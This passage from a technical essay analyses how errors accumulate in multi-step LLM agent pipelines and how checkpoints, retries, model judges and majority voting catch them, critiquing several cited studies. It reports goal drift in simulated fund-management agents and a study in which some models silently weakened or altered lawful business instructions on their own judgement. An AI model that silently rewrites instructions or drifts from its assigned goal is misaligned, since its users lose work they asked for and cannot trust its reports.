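The expected total grows at most in proportion to T, and the allowance for random variation grows with the square root of T. As in a tolerance stack, the average error matters more as the chain gets longer.

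The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and chains of 10 to 60 steps. At 60 steps, there were only six chains per setting. Distortion was about 0.5 per step throughout. After ten steps, Qwen2-7B's total distortion was 5.26, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so nearly all of it was error common to the chains.

Fan and colleagues conclude that errors don't grow exponentially, but their measure, D(T), could never have done so because it is a sum of scores that are each at most 1. The constant rate per step is more informative, because it means the sixtieth answer was about as good as the first. The DELEGATE-52 score describes the current state of one document, whereas D(T) adds up the faults of separate answers and so can rise without the agent's work getting worse.

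The bound is also very loose. With α at its maximum of 1, β at 0.7 and η at 5%, the allowance for variation is 10.6 × √T. At an average distortion of 0.5 per step, the limit exceeds the highest possible total for chains shorter than about 450 steps. Fan and colleagues used a smaller allowance estimated from their data, but their limit for Qwen2-7B's ten steps was still 9.15, when the highest possible total was 10.

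The finding that "semantic weighting reduces distortion by 80%" reflects a change in the measure, not in the agents' answers. Raising λ from 0 to 1 replaces a strict comparison of facts with a more lenient comparison of meaning. Given the average distortion of 0.5 at equal weights, the 80% reduction implies a factual distortion of about 0.83 per step. Either these small models got most facts wrong or the matching was too strict.

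The advice to re-ground an agent about every nine steps comes from the assumed decay factor of 0.7 per step, since 0.7⁹ is about 4%. *Provably Reliable Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a poster on the same work by Fan, Tan and colleagues, proposes running tool chains with "error budgets" and lists a test of re-grounding on live tools as future work.

### Bias and variance in repeated runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models make the same mistakes each time or different ones. They used a standard formula:

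Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that is the same in every run of a task, and variance measures how much the runs differ. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance *incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their errors on hard tasks weren't reliably less incoherent.

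Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while bias grows. If squared bias rises from 4 to 9 and variance rises from 4 to 27, incoherence goes up from 50% to 75%. This is one reason that higher incoherence in long tasks doesn't imply that errors are random and grow only with the square root of the number of steps.

More importantly, the variance is between runs, not between the steps of one run. Suppose the analyst agent sometimes converts a company's nine overseas revenue figures at last year's exchange rate. Whether it does so may be random from one run to the next, but in an affected run all nine figures are off in the same direction. The errors therefore add up in full, like a deviation shared by every metal plate in a stack.

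Separating bias from variance still helps in choosing a remedy, because a fixed correction works only for bias. Hägele and colleagues reduced variance by combining several attempts, though they note this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible.

### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also drift gradually from its assigned task. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. In the harder tests, the agent's overall goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund. As a means to that goal, it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters, and then return to minimising emissions. In some versions, it also received news articles and emails from colleagues urging it to keep pursuing profit.

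The drift score compares the agent with a baseline run without such distractions. If the agent puts 80% of the available money into low-emission shares in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. A second score measures how many of the old, high-emission shares the agent fails to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. The other three models generally drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. A review of only the changes an agent made would miss this kind of drift.

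Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, so the length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as in self-conditioning, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong shares when it continued from a record that GPT-4o mini had written, so an agent may pick up drift at a handoff.

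The emails and articles all pushed in one direction, so they should produce a bias rather than random errors that cancel out. But the score can also make random variation look like drift, because it counts deviations away from the goal but records deviations towards it as zero. If an agent's share of low-emission purchases varied randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average score would be 0.04, so scores that small are weak evidence of drift. Under the outside pressure alone, with a prompt that only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, far too high for random variation of that size to explain.

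Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best one. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied drift in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In their example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs, but the agent searches three more times for the same film. A second agent, trained to watch for such detours and intervene, raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points on average, with about one intervention per task. An untrained second agent raised them by 1.84 points, and made results worse in a multi-agent system. These scores are for finished tasks, so they don't show how quickly drift builds up.

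### Who decides how much deviation is acceptable

A tolerance requires an intended value and someone with the authority to decide how much deviation from it is acceptable. A machine's designer normally supplies both, but in these studies the researchers had to choose them. Laban and colleagues decided that a recipe's tips matter half as much as its ingredients, and that a model is ready for a field if it scores 98. Arike and colleagues used the agent's undisturbed behaviour as the intended value, so an agent that neglected its goal from the start could still get a perfect score. An AI judge isn't an easy substitute for the researchers' judgment. On the harder comparisons, GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the DELEGATE-52 scores.

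A model may also change instructions to fit its own idea of what is acceptable. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests each, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When he questioned 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

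These percentages measure how often a model changed an instruction, not how much it changed the meaning. When stages are chained, the direction of the changes also matters. If the same model runs every stage and tends to soften firm wording, the changes probably won't cancel out.

The person who gives the order is best placed to set the tolerance, which can vary with the kind of change. The investment firm might allow no change to a figure or a warning, allow a change of emphasis if the agent reports it, and leave the phrasing to the writer. It would also have to specify which version each stage should check its work against. If five stages each soften a warning slightly and check it only against the previous version, the warning can be lost from the finished report even though every stage stayed within its tolerance. Machinists avoid a similar build-up by measuring each hole from one fixed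 edge instead of from the previous hole, and the firm could likewise compare every version with the original warning.

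## What checkpoints catch, what they cost and where to put them

A checkpoint is a point where a program, a model or a person checks an intermediate result before the pipeline continues. Comparing every version of a report with the original warning is one example. A checkpoint can let a wrong result through (a false accept) or turn away a right one (a false reject). Even a checkpoint that makes both mistakes fairly often can remove most errors if the agent tries again after each rejection. How many it removes in practice depends on whether its mistakes are random or recur on the same results.

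### Error rates after a check with retries

Suppose a step gives a wrong result with probability e. The checkpoint accepts a wrong result with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. After a rejection, the agent repeats the step under the same conditions until the checkpoint accepts a result.

An attempt is wrong and accepted with probability e × a, and right and accepted with probability (1 − e)(1 − b). Rejected attempts leave nothing behind, so the error rate after the checkpoint is the share of accepted results that are wrong:

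q = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − b))

The denominator is the chance that the checkpoint accepts any given attempt, and 1 divided by it is the average number of attempts.

With a step error of 5%, a false accept rate of 20% and a false reject rate of 10%, 1.0% of attempts are wrong and accepted, and 85.5% are right and accepted. The error rate among accepted attempts is 0.010/0.865, or about 1.2%. A chain of ten such steps succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 60% without checks, and each step takes 1.16 attempts on average.

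*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for t independent checks that must all accept, with a replaced by aᵗ and 1 − b by (1 − b)ᵗ. Two checks would reduce the error rate in the example to about 0.26%, and a ten-step chain would succeed 97% of the time.

The gain depends on the retries. If the pipeline stopped at the first rejection, only 23% of runs would get through all ten steps and 21% would finish with a correct result, compared with 60% with no checks. Checkpoints without retries therefore make sense when a wrong result is much worse than no result.

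Halving the false accept rate to 10% roughly halves the remaining errors, to 0.6%. False rejects mostly slow the pipeline. Raising their rate from 10% to 50% increases the average number of attempts from 1.16 to 2.1 and also raises the remaining error rate to 2.1%, because the checkpoint discards more of the correct results.

### What tests, models and people can see

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a model judge on simulated customer service. In a retail setting, the judge rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs (61%), but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a smaller airline test, it rejected 61% of invalid runs and 41% of correct ones. The judge used the same model as the agent and received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters. It had no access to the database, so it couldn't check whether a promised refund had gone through.

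Judges of mathematical answers make mistakes at similar rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500.

An automatic test can inspect exact values and the state of a database, but it checks only what its author thought of. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write tests for 222 agent tasks and ran them on 4,993 solutions already labeled valid or invalid. GPT-6 Astra's tests did best, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. Every model's tests were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

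The table puts these rates into the formula, with a step error of 5%.

| Check | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected | Errors left | Attempts per step | Ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20% | 10% | 1.2% | 1.16 | 89% |
| Model judge, retail | 39% | 17% | 2.4% | 1.24 | 78% |
| Model judge, airline | 39% | 41% | 3.4% | 1.73 | 71% |
| Model judge, maths | 34% | 16% | 2.1% | 1.23 | 81% |
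| Tests written by GPT-6 Astra | 5% | 33% | 0.4% | 1.56 | 96% |

The last row is far too optimistic because the false rejects aren't random. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of each model's false rejects came from tests that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, Astra wrote a test that allowed only the tools on a list. The list left out a harmless query that the task permitted, so the test rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra's trial solutions didn't use that query, so they could not expose the mistake.

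An agent can't get past such a test by retrying. If nine tenths of Astra's false rejects came from tests of this kind, about 29% of steps would never pass, and 3% of ten-step chains would finish. Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that a test accepts a correct solution, then trying it on other solutions the task allows.

Many pipelines check only whether an output has the right format, such as a table with all its columns. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows that decisions can pass such a check and still be unsuccessful. The study gave GLM-5.2 evidence from 60 consumer complaints in a clean version and three damaged ones, with details compressed away, items missing or contradictions added. When the evidence was damaged, the share of decisions in a valid format rose from 51% to between 58% and 85%, while the share that counted as successful fell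 from 51% to zero. A later audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs, but the next stage repaired none of the 112 cases it could be scored on.

Rahman counted an output as successful only if the model itself judged the case valid, so a stage that rightly reported missing evidence counted as a failure. The zeros therefore don't show that every decision was wrong, but a format check would have shown an improvement when the evidence had become worse.

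A human reviewer can open the filing, ask the client what the report is for and notice an omission that no checklist mentions. But reviewers' time is limited, and when errors are rare, most flags are false alarms. Suppose 20 of the firm's 400 reports are bad, and the firm uses the checkpoint from the first example to choose which reports a person reads. The checkpoint flags 16 of the bad reports and misses the other four, and it also flags 38 good ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that look for invented citations, gives a more extreme case. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the best independent verifier's flags are right, so a person would have to look up about six flagged citations to find one fake.

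Human reviewers also depend on the output the models give them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes economic theory research in which one model proposes results, another tries to refute them, and a person sorts the objections. A flawed lemma that both models accept would go unnoticed, and the paper does not measure how well the person sorted the objections.

### Checks that miss the same errors

Adding judges helps much less than the formula predicts, because the same wrong answers tend to get past all of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 got past at least six of eight model judges. If each judge independently accepted 40% of wrong answers, only about 5% would get past six or more.

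Adding judges can make the accepted results worse. Suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing enough to fool a judge 70% of the time, and the other half never fool anyone. One judge accepts 35% of all wrong answers, but the majority of a large panel accepts 50%, because nearly every convincing answer gets a majority. If one judge accepts 90% of right answers, the panel can raise that to at most 100%, so wrong answers gain more than right ones. Iyengar proves that when the number of attempts is unlimited, whether a majority vote helps or hurts depends on which gain is larger. In tests with real judges, more votes made results worse on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

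Checkpoints also help less when tasks vary in difficulty. In the firm's mixture of clean and messy companies, the average step error is also 5%, but 81% of ten-step runs succeed without checks. The checkpoint from the first example raises this to 90%, a gain of nine points, whereas the gain would be 29 points if the error rate were a uniform 5%. Success on messy companies rises from 0.5% to 24%, but most runs on clean companies would have succeeded anyway. These figures assume that the checkpoint is equally accurate on both kinds of company. Iyengar found that real judges' accuracy varies with difficulty, which makes forecasts from average error rates unreliable.

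Results that pass only after several attempts deserve extra suspicion. In the same mixture, 1.2% of the steps that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 6.8% of those that pass on the third. The rate is higher because about half of the steps that pass on the third attempt come from messy companies. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical answers. Human experts found more false accepts among problems that had needed more attempts, and model judges underestimated the issue.

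In the extreme case, an agent can't do a step at all, so every attempt is wrong, but each has a 20% chance of passing the checkpoint. The chance of a false accept is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. With unlimited retries, the pipeline is certain to accept a wrong result instead of reporting a failure. *VReAct* (2026) therefore limits the number of rejections at each level of checking. When a level reaches its limit, the system declines to answer and names that level, so a person knows where to start.

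### What the agent remembers when it tries again

The formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but many agents keep the failed attempt in their context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that has to get T steps right in a row. Each step fails with probability e₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability e₁ on later ones. With p₀ = (1 − e₀)ᵀ and p₁ = (1 − e₁)ᵀ, the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

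P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang also derives an optimal depth, the number of steps a pipeline should have if the agent can afford B steps in total:

T* = √(B × ln(1 − e₁) / ln(1 − e₀))

This result is wrong. Yang treats a maximum as a minimum because of a sign error in the proof. In the model, a deeper pipeline has a lower chance of success per attempt and allows fewer attempts, so its overall chance of success can only fall. With a budget of 40 steps, an e₀ of 12% and an e₁ of 30%, the formula puts the best depth at between ten and eleven steps. Yet by Yang's own success formula, four attempts at a ten-step pipeline give a 34% chance of success, while eight attempts at a five-step pipeline give 87%. The model leaves out the reason for having more steps, which is that some tasks need them.

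The evidence for the model is weak too. One coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three, when independent attempts would have given 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts left in the context, and calculates that they raised the error rate per step about sevenfold. But Yang derived that figure from this one result, so the model was certain to fit it. Another agent, which started afresh each time, fell even further short, solving 49.5% within five attempts compared with a prediction of 86.7%. Yang explains that gap by some tasks being harder than others, which could also account for much of the first gap.

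Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, directly measured the effect of a failed attempt, though only in very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). When the models had four possible actions, leaving a failed call and its error message in the context raised the probability of repeating the call from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, and telling the models not to repeat it didn't help.

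Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most probable output repeats itself when given the same context. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure worked better, removing 76% of the effect. A larger model that samples its answers at random would vary more after a clean restart, so the two methods may not rank the same way there.

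Describing a failure doesn't help if the description gets the cause wrong. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents restarted visual puzzles they had made unsolvable. The same failure recurred in 12 of 18 runs when the researchers cleared the history, 16 when they kept it with a summary, and 15 when the agent wrote a structured account of what had gone wrong. Those differences are too small to rank the methods. In 24 structured accounts from an earlier round, the agents always blamed execution or missing observations and never proposed a different plan.

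The right response also depends on the kind of error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) advises repeating the same call after a temporary failure, such as a server that doesn't respond. If the error message names the value the call needs, the agent should use that value. If neither would help, it should stop and tell the user.

On a long task, the agent also has to decide whether to abandon a run before it finishes. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that accurate predictions of failure aren't enough for this decision. Suppose half of all runs would fail, and a monitor correctly identifies 90% of those and 90% of the runs that would succeed. Restarting every run it predicts will fail means restarting half of all runs, including 5% of the total that would have succeeded. Overall success falls by 5 percentage points if none of the restarted runs succeed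 in the time left, but rises by 35 points if 80% of them do.

In Jain and Vedam's tests on 19 software problems, restarting appeared to improve one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the gain came from a single failed run. Restarting would have lowered a second model's success rate by 42.29 points. They found too little data to settle any of the 103 decisions they examined.

### The hallucination snowball

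Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a pipeline with the same four stages as the investment firm's, in which only the researcher saw the companies' filings. They planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 financial questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They tested how well two checks found the errors at each stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as a suspicious auditor without access to the filings, and the other was a program that compared numbers with reference values.

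A second experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and tracked how many planted errors remained in the text. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Text of the | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Still present, no checks | Still present, gates at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% | 70.2% |
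| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as raw figures turn into calculations and then into prose. This is plausible because an auditor who reads that costs rose by 8.3% can't easily tell that last year's costs were wrong. But detection in the first experiment may have fallen partly just because some errors were no longer there to find. In the second experiment, almost 40% of the planted errors had dropped out of the final text even without checks.

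The study's main result is that gates at every handoff left 16.2% of errors in the final report, while the same check at the end left 58.4%. Singh and Pawar read this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, the end check could only detect errors and couldn't change the report, so its result could hardly differ from the 60.7% left without checks. The gates marked wrong values and passed corrections to the next agent. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of checking early with the effect of being able to correct errors. An end check that could also make corrections might have removed many errors, since the program could still find 67.1% of them in the reviewer's text.

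The gates also had reference values to compare with, which the firm wouldn't have. If it had a reliable list of the correct figures, it could give that list to the analyst. A real gate would have to look up each figure in the filing again and would sometimes misread it. Singh and Pawar also tested only fairly large errors, of 5% or more, and the gates ignored differences of up to 2%.

The three gates found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the 346 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, 10.6% of the errors (24.6% × 48.3% × 89.3%) would have got past all three. In fact 23.1% did. The first gate alone missed 24.6%, so the other two together caught only another 1.5% of the total. All three gates used the same program, so a number format it couldn't handle at one gate would probably cause a miss at the others too. This is a common-cause failure, like the wrong answers that six out of eight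 judges accept.

Singh and Pawar advise placing the first gate right after the researcher and consider the third gate, after the writer, poor value because 89.3% of errors escape it. But that figure includes errors that were no longer in the text by then. Only 24.6% of errors remained in the writer's text, and the third gate found about 43% of those. By the same calculation, the second gate found 74% of the errors that reached it, almost as high a share as the first.

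The last column of the table also suggests that the first gate removed fewer errors by itself than its detection rate implies. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. The largest drop came after the second gate, which flagged many of the same errors again. Some of that drop may be a delayed effect of the first gate's corrections, but the study did not test the first gate alone.

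Finding an error was also easier than getting the right value into the report. Together, the gates caught 76.9% of the errors, but the final reports contained the correct value for only 54.0%. For a third of the errors they caught, the next agent left a gap where the wrong number had been. The gates rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions.

### Choosing where to check

Checks can cost far more than the work they check. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that a single verifier could multiply the cost of a task by up to 53.2 and its running time by up to 28.9, because some verifiers generate several answers or have models debate. Simple checks are much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues' judge added less than one cent per run, and Zhao and colleagues found that a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra cost 0.874 times as much as the calculation it checked. At that ratio, checking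 every step in the first example would take the equivalent of about 2.2 calls per step instead of one. Anchan and Sen note that when the token budget is fixed, a check and a possible retry leave fewer tokens for the work itself, so even a good check may not be worth running.

The pipeline can save money by checking less often. Suppose it checks every k steps, and a rejection means redoing all k. If the check never makes a mistake and costs c calls, Zhao and colleagues show that the expected cost of n steps is

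cost = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)⁻ᵏ

Longer segments need fewer checks, but each failed segment wastes more work. When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the best spacing is roughly √(c/e) steps, where c is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and e is the error rate per step.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on chains of 16 calculations with 16-digit numbers. Astra got 4.9% of steps wrong, and only 51 of 100 unchecked chains were right. If a check takes one call, the formula gives 33.6 calls per chain for checking every step, 24.4 for checking every four steps and 38.0 for one check at the end. The measured figure for every four steps was 24.2. When a check took 16 calls, a single check at the end used the fewest calls overall. In a final test with Astra's figure of 0.874 calls per check, checking every four steps used the fewest calls of the policies that reliably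 met the 90% success target, and only one chain in 100 failed.

These tests used a program that calculated the right answer as the check, although the final test priced it the same as Astra's much less certain judgement. The formula also assumes that checking four steps costs no more than checking one. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it may when a model has to read all the work, checking every step is cheapest again.

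Even spacing makes sense when all steps are alike, but in pipelines with different stages, some errors do more damage than others. Ro and colleagues planted faults in more than 100 workflows and recorded over 15,000 runs. Errors in the last stage harmed the result most, since no later stage could repair them. Errors in the first stage came next, followed by those in stages that combined many inputs. *Sherlock* therefore checks the last stage first, then the first stage, and then the others, starting with those that have the most inputs. This placement, combined with a method for choosing the type of check, raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no checks. The agents ran on a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the gain may be smaller for better models.

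This order seems to contradict Singh and Pawar's advice to start with the first handoff, but they planted errors only in the researcher's output, so later checks had no new errors to find. Suppose instead that each of the firm's four stages gets 5% of reports wrong and the checkpoint from the first example is equally accurate after every stage. A report rejected at the end has to go through all four stages again.

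| Where the firm checks | Reports correct | Stage runs per report | Checks per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81.5% | 4 | 0 |
| After the researcher only | 84.7% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| At the end only | 95.2% | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| After every stage | 95.5% | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A check at the end is almost as good as four checks, as long as it has access to the filings and can send the report back. If errors become harder to see and the final check passes half of the bad reports instead of a fifth, only 88.8% of reports are correct. The firm would then gain more by also checking the researcher's table against the filing, which is easiest before anyone has used the table in calculations.

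The best arrangement depends on error rates that the firm has to measure. Iyengar compared several rules of thumb for dividing a budget between attempts and checks, such as always using the strongest model. Each lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. A method that first measured the models and checks on a small set of labelled tasks came within 0.8 points of the best choice every time.

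*Sherlock* also saves time by letting later stages start while a check is still running. If the check changes the earlier result substantially, the system discards the later work and runs it again. Starting early cut the total time by up to 48.7%, but it is safe only while the system can undo everything the later stages do. A check on a payment or an email therefore has to finish before the agent sends it. Zhang and colleagues' judge ran after the agent had finished, so rejecting a run could leave a mistaken refund or cancellation in place.

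## Repeating a step and voting on the answer

Another way to catch errors is to have several agents do the same step separately and take the answer most of them give. Engineers use a simple version of this method to protect messages on a noisy line. They send every bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value, which is still right if one copy is garbled. Suppose three agents each get a step wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least two of them are wrong only 0.7% of the time, so a chain of ten such steps succeeds 93% of the time, compared with 60% with one agent per step.

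### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this idea much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with a system called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, models working alone solved it reliably only up to five or six disks.

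MAKER splits the task into the smallest possible steps, so each call to the model makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Leaving out the rest of the history prevents errors caused by a long context.

Several calls then attempt the same move independently. The system keeps making calls until one answer has k more votes than any other, and only identical answers count as the same vote. It discards answers longer than 750 tokens. It also discards badly formatted answers, which many systems would try to repair, because Meyerson and colleagues suspected that such answers came from confused reasoning.

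To calculate how reliable the vote is, they assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Let p be the chance that one vote is right. For every sequence of votes that gives the right answer a lead of k, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winning side always has exactly k more votes, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The chance that the vote gets the step right is therefore

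P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 95%, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 19 times rarer.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong steps | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | practically never | practically never | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 362 | 6% | practically never | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,860 | 86% | practically never | 3.3 |
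| 4 | 1 in 130,000 | 99% | 0.05% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 99.96% | 67% | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 47 million | 99.998% | 98% | 6.7 |

A task a thousand times as long needs a lead only two or three votes larger. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

This works only if the steps are small. If each call made 100 moves, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at p = 95%, reaching the same lead would cost about 160 times as much per move with 100 moves per call as with one, and 1.6 times as much with ten.

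The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, because it had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models tested. A lead of 3 votes was enough for a predicted success rate of at least 95%, and the run finished without an error.

The run also showed some dependence between votes. If every step had the same error rate and the votes were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed many of the double errors but barely changed the average error rate.

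One move needed 18 votes. In sample answers for that move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it tried to move a disk onto the wrong one. The wrong answers described the resulting position in two ways, which split their votes.

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the winning strategy for the puzzle, which a short program could have solved, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan. They say that finding the plan is a separate problem. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to split up a multiplication. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

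### Steps where the wrong answer is more popular

The formula assumes that the votes are independent enough and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step, though not necessarily with a majority. If 40% of votes are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will normally win. But if the other 60% all go to one wrong answer, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives the right result only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 gives it 2% of the time.

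*LEAD* found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row. It needs far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi, 168 with 12 checkers on each side. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini got some wrong more than half the time. A typical mistake was to leave out one red checker when writing down a long row of identical letters.

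The remedy was to let the model look ahead. The system gets several separate predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model generate eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the disputed move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

A move can be hard at the start of an answer but easy a little later. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its answer began at that move, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

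| Checkers per side | Single moves, no voting | Single moves, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

At 13 checkers, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. It can also miss an error that all the first predictions share, because it looks ahead only when they disagree. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers a side, the researchers had to raise the number of first predictions from 17 to 70 to avoid such false agreement.

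The models mostly struggled with different moves, so a mixed group might do better, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't test the simpler fix of numbering the checkers so that the model never has to copy a long row of identical letters.

### Voting on only part of the work

The MD5 computation described in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* is an example of voting on only some of the work. One copy of gpt-oss-120b, the driver, made a sequence of 196 tool calls and carried four large numbers from each call to the next. In the main test, ordinary programs did the arithmetic. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a result, and 21 of those were right. Another 71 runs produced no result, though some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped.

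In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the programs. It did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer. Voting corrected almost all of its arithmetic errors, and the two copies computed an MD5 value without an exact calculator. The paper gives no success rate for this version.

Most failures came from the driver, whose output was not put to a vote. It put numbers in the wrong order or skipped calls, and a run with one of these mistakes still failed after all the arithmetic was corrected. Some of the driver's mistakes also recurred too consistently for simple repetition to fix them reliably. In seven long runs, it jumped from round 39 of the procedure to round 48, and none of those runs succeeded.

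### What the Six Sigma Agent measured

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much bigger claim for voting on business tasks. Its system collects five answers for each action and up to 13 if the vote is close. Using models that get 5% of actions wrong, the paper reports meeting the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities, on financial documents, customer support and contracts. It describes this as a 14,700-fold improvement over a single agent.

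According to an appendix, the defect rates come from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of a wrong majority when errors are independent. The rates were therefore calculated, not counted in the three business uses.

The calculation doesn't support the claim either. With 13 independent votes, the formula gives about one defect per million, not 3.4. But only about 11% of actions had votes close enough to trigger more answers. By the same formula, at least four of the first five answers would be wrong in about 30 cases per million. If those wrong answers agreed with each other, the vote wouldn't be close, and the system would normally accept the error.

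Patel and colleagues do report some observations, including the share of close votes and the correlation between errors. The correlation was 0.42 at first, 0.18 when they varied the randomness of the model's answers, and about 0.08 when they used different model families. They also give a limit on the error rate when errors are correlated:

error with voting ≤ (1 − ρ) × error if independent + ρ × p

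In this formula, p is the error rate of a single answer and ρ is the correlation. When p is 5% and ρ is 0.08, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million. Patel and colleagues conclude that their design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but by their formula, 13 votes can guarantee the Six Sigma standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

### Common-cause failure

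Common-cause failures can also affect voters. If a shared model, training data, prompt or input leads most of them to the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

The average error rate doesn't show how much voting can help. Suppose agents get 5% of answers wrong. If the risk is 5% on every step, enough votes will remove practically all errors. But if the agents always fail on 4% of steps and fail about 1% of the time on the rest, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 4%. A chain of ten steps would then succeed at most about 66% of the time.

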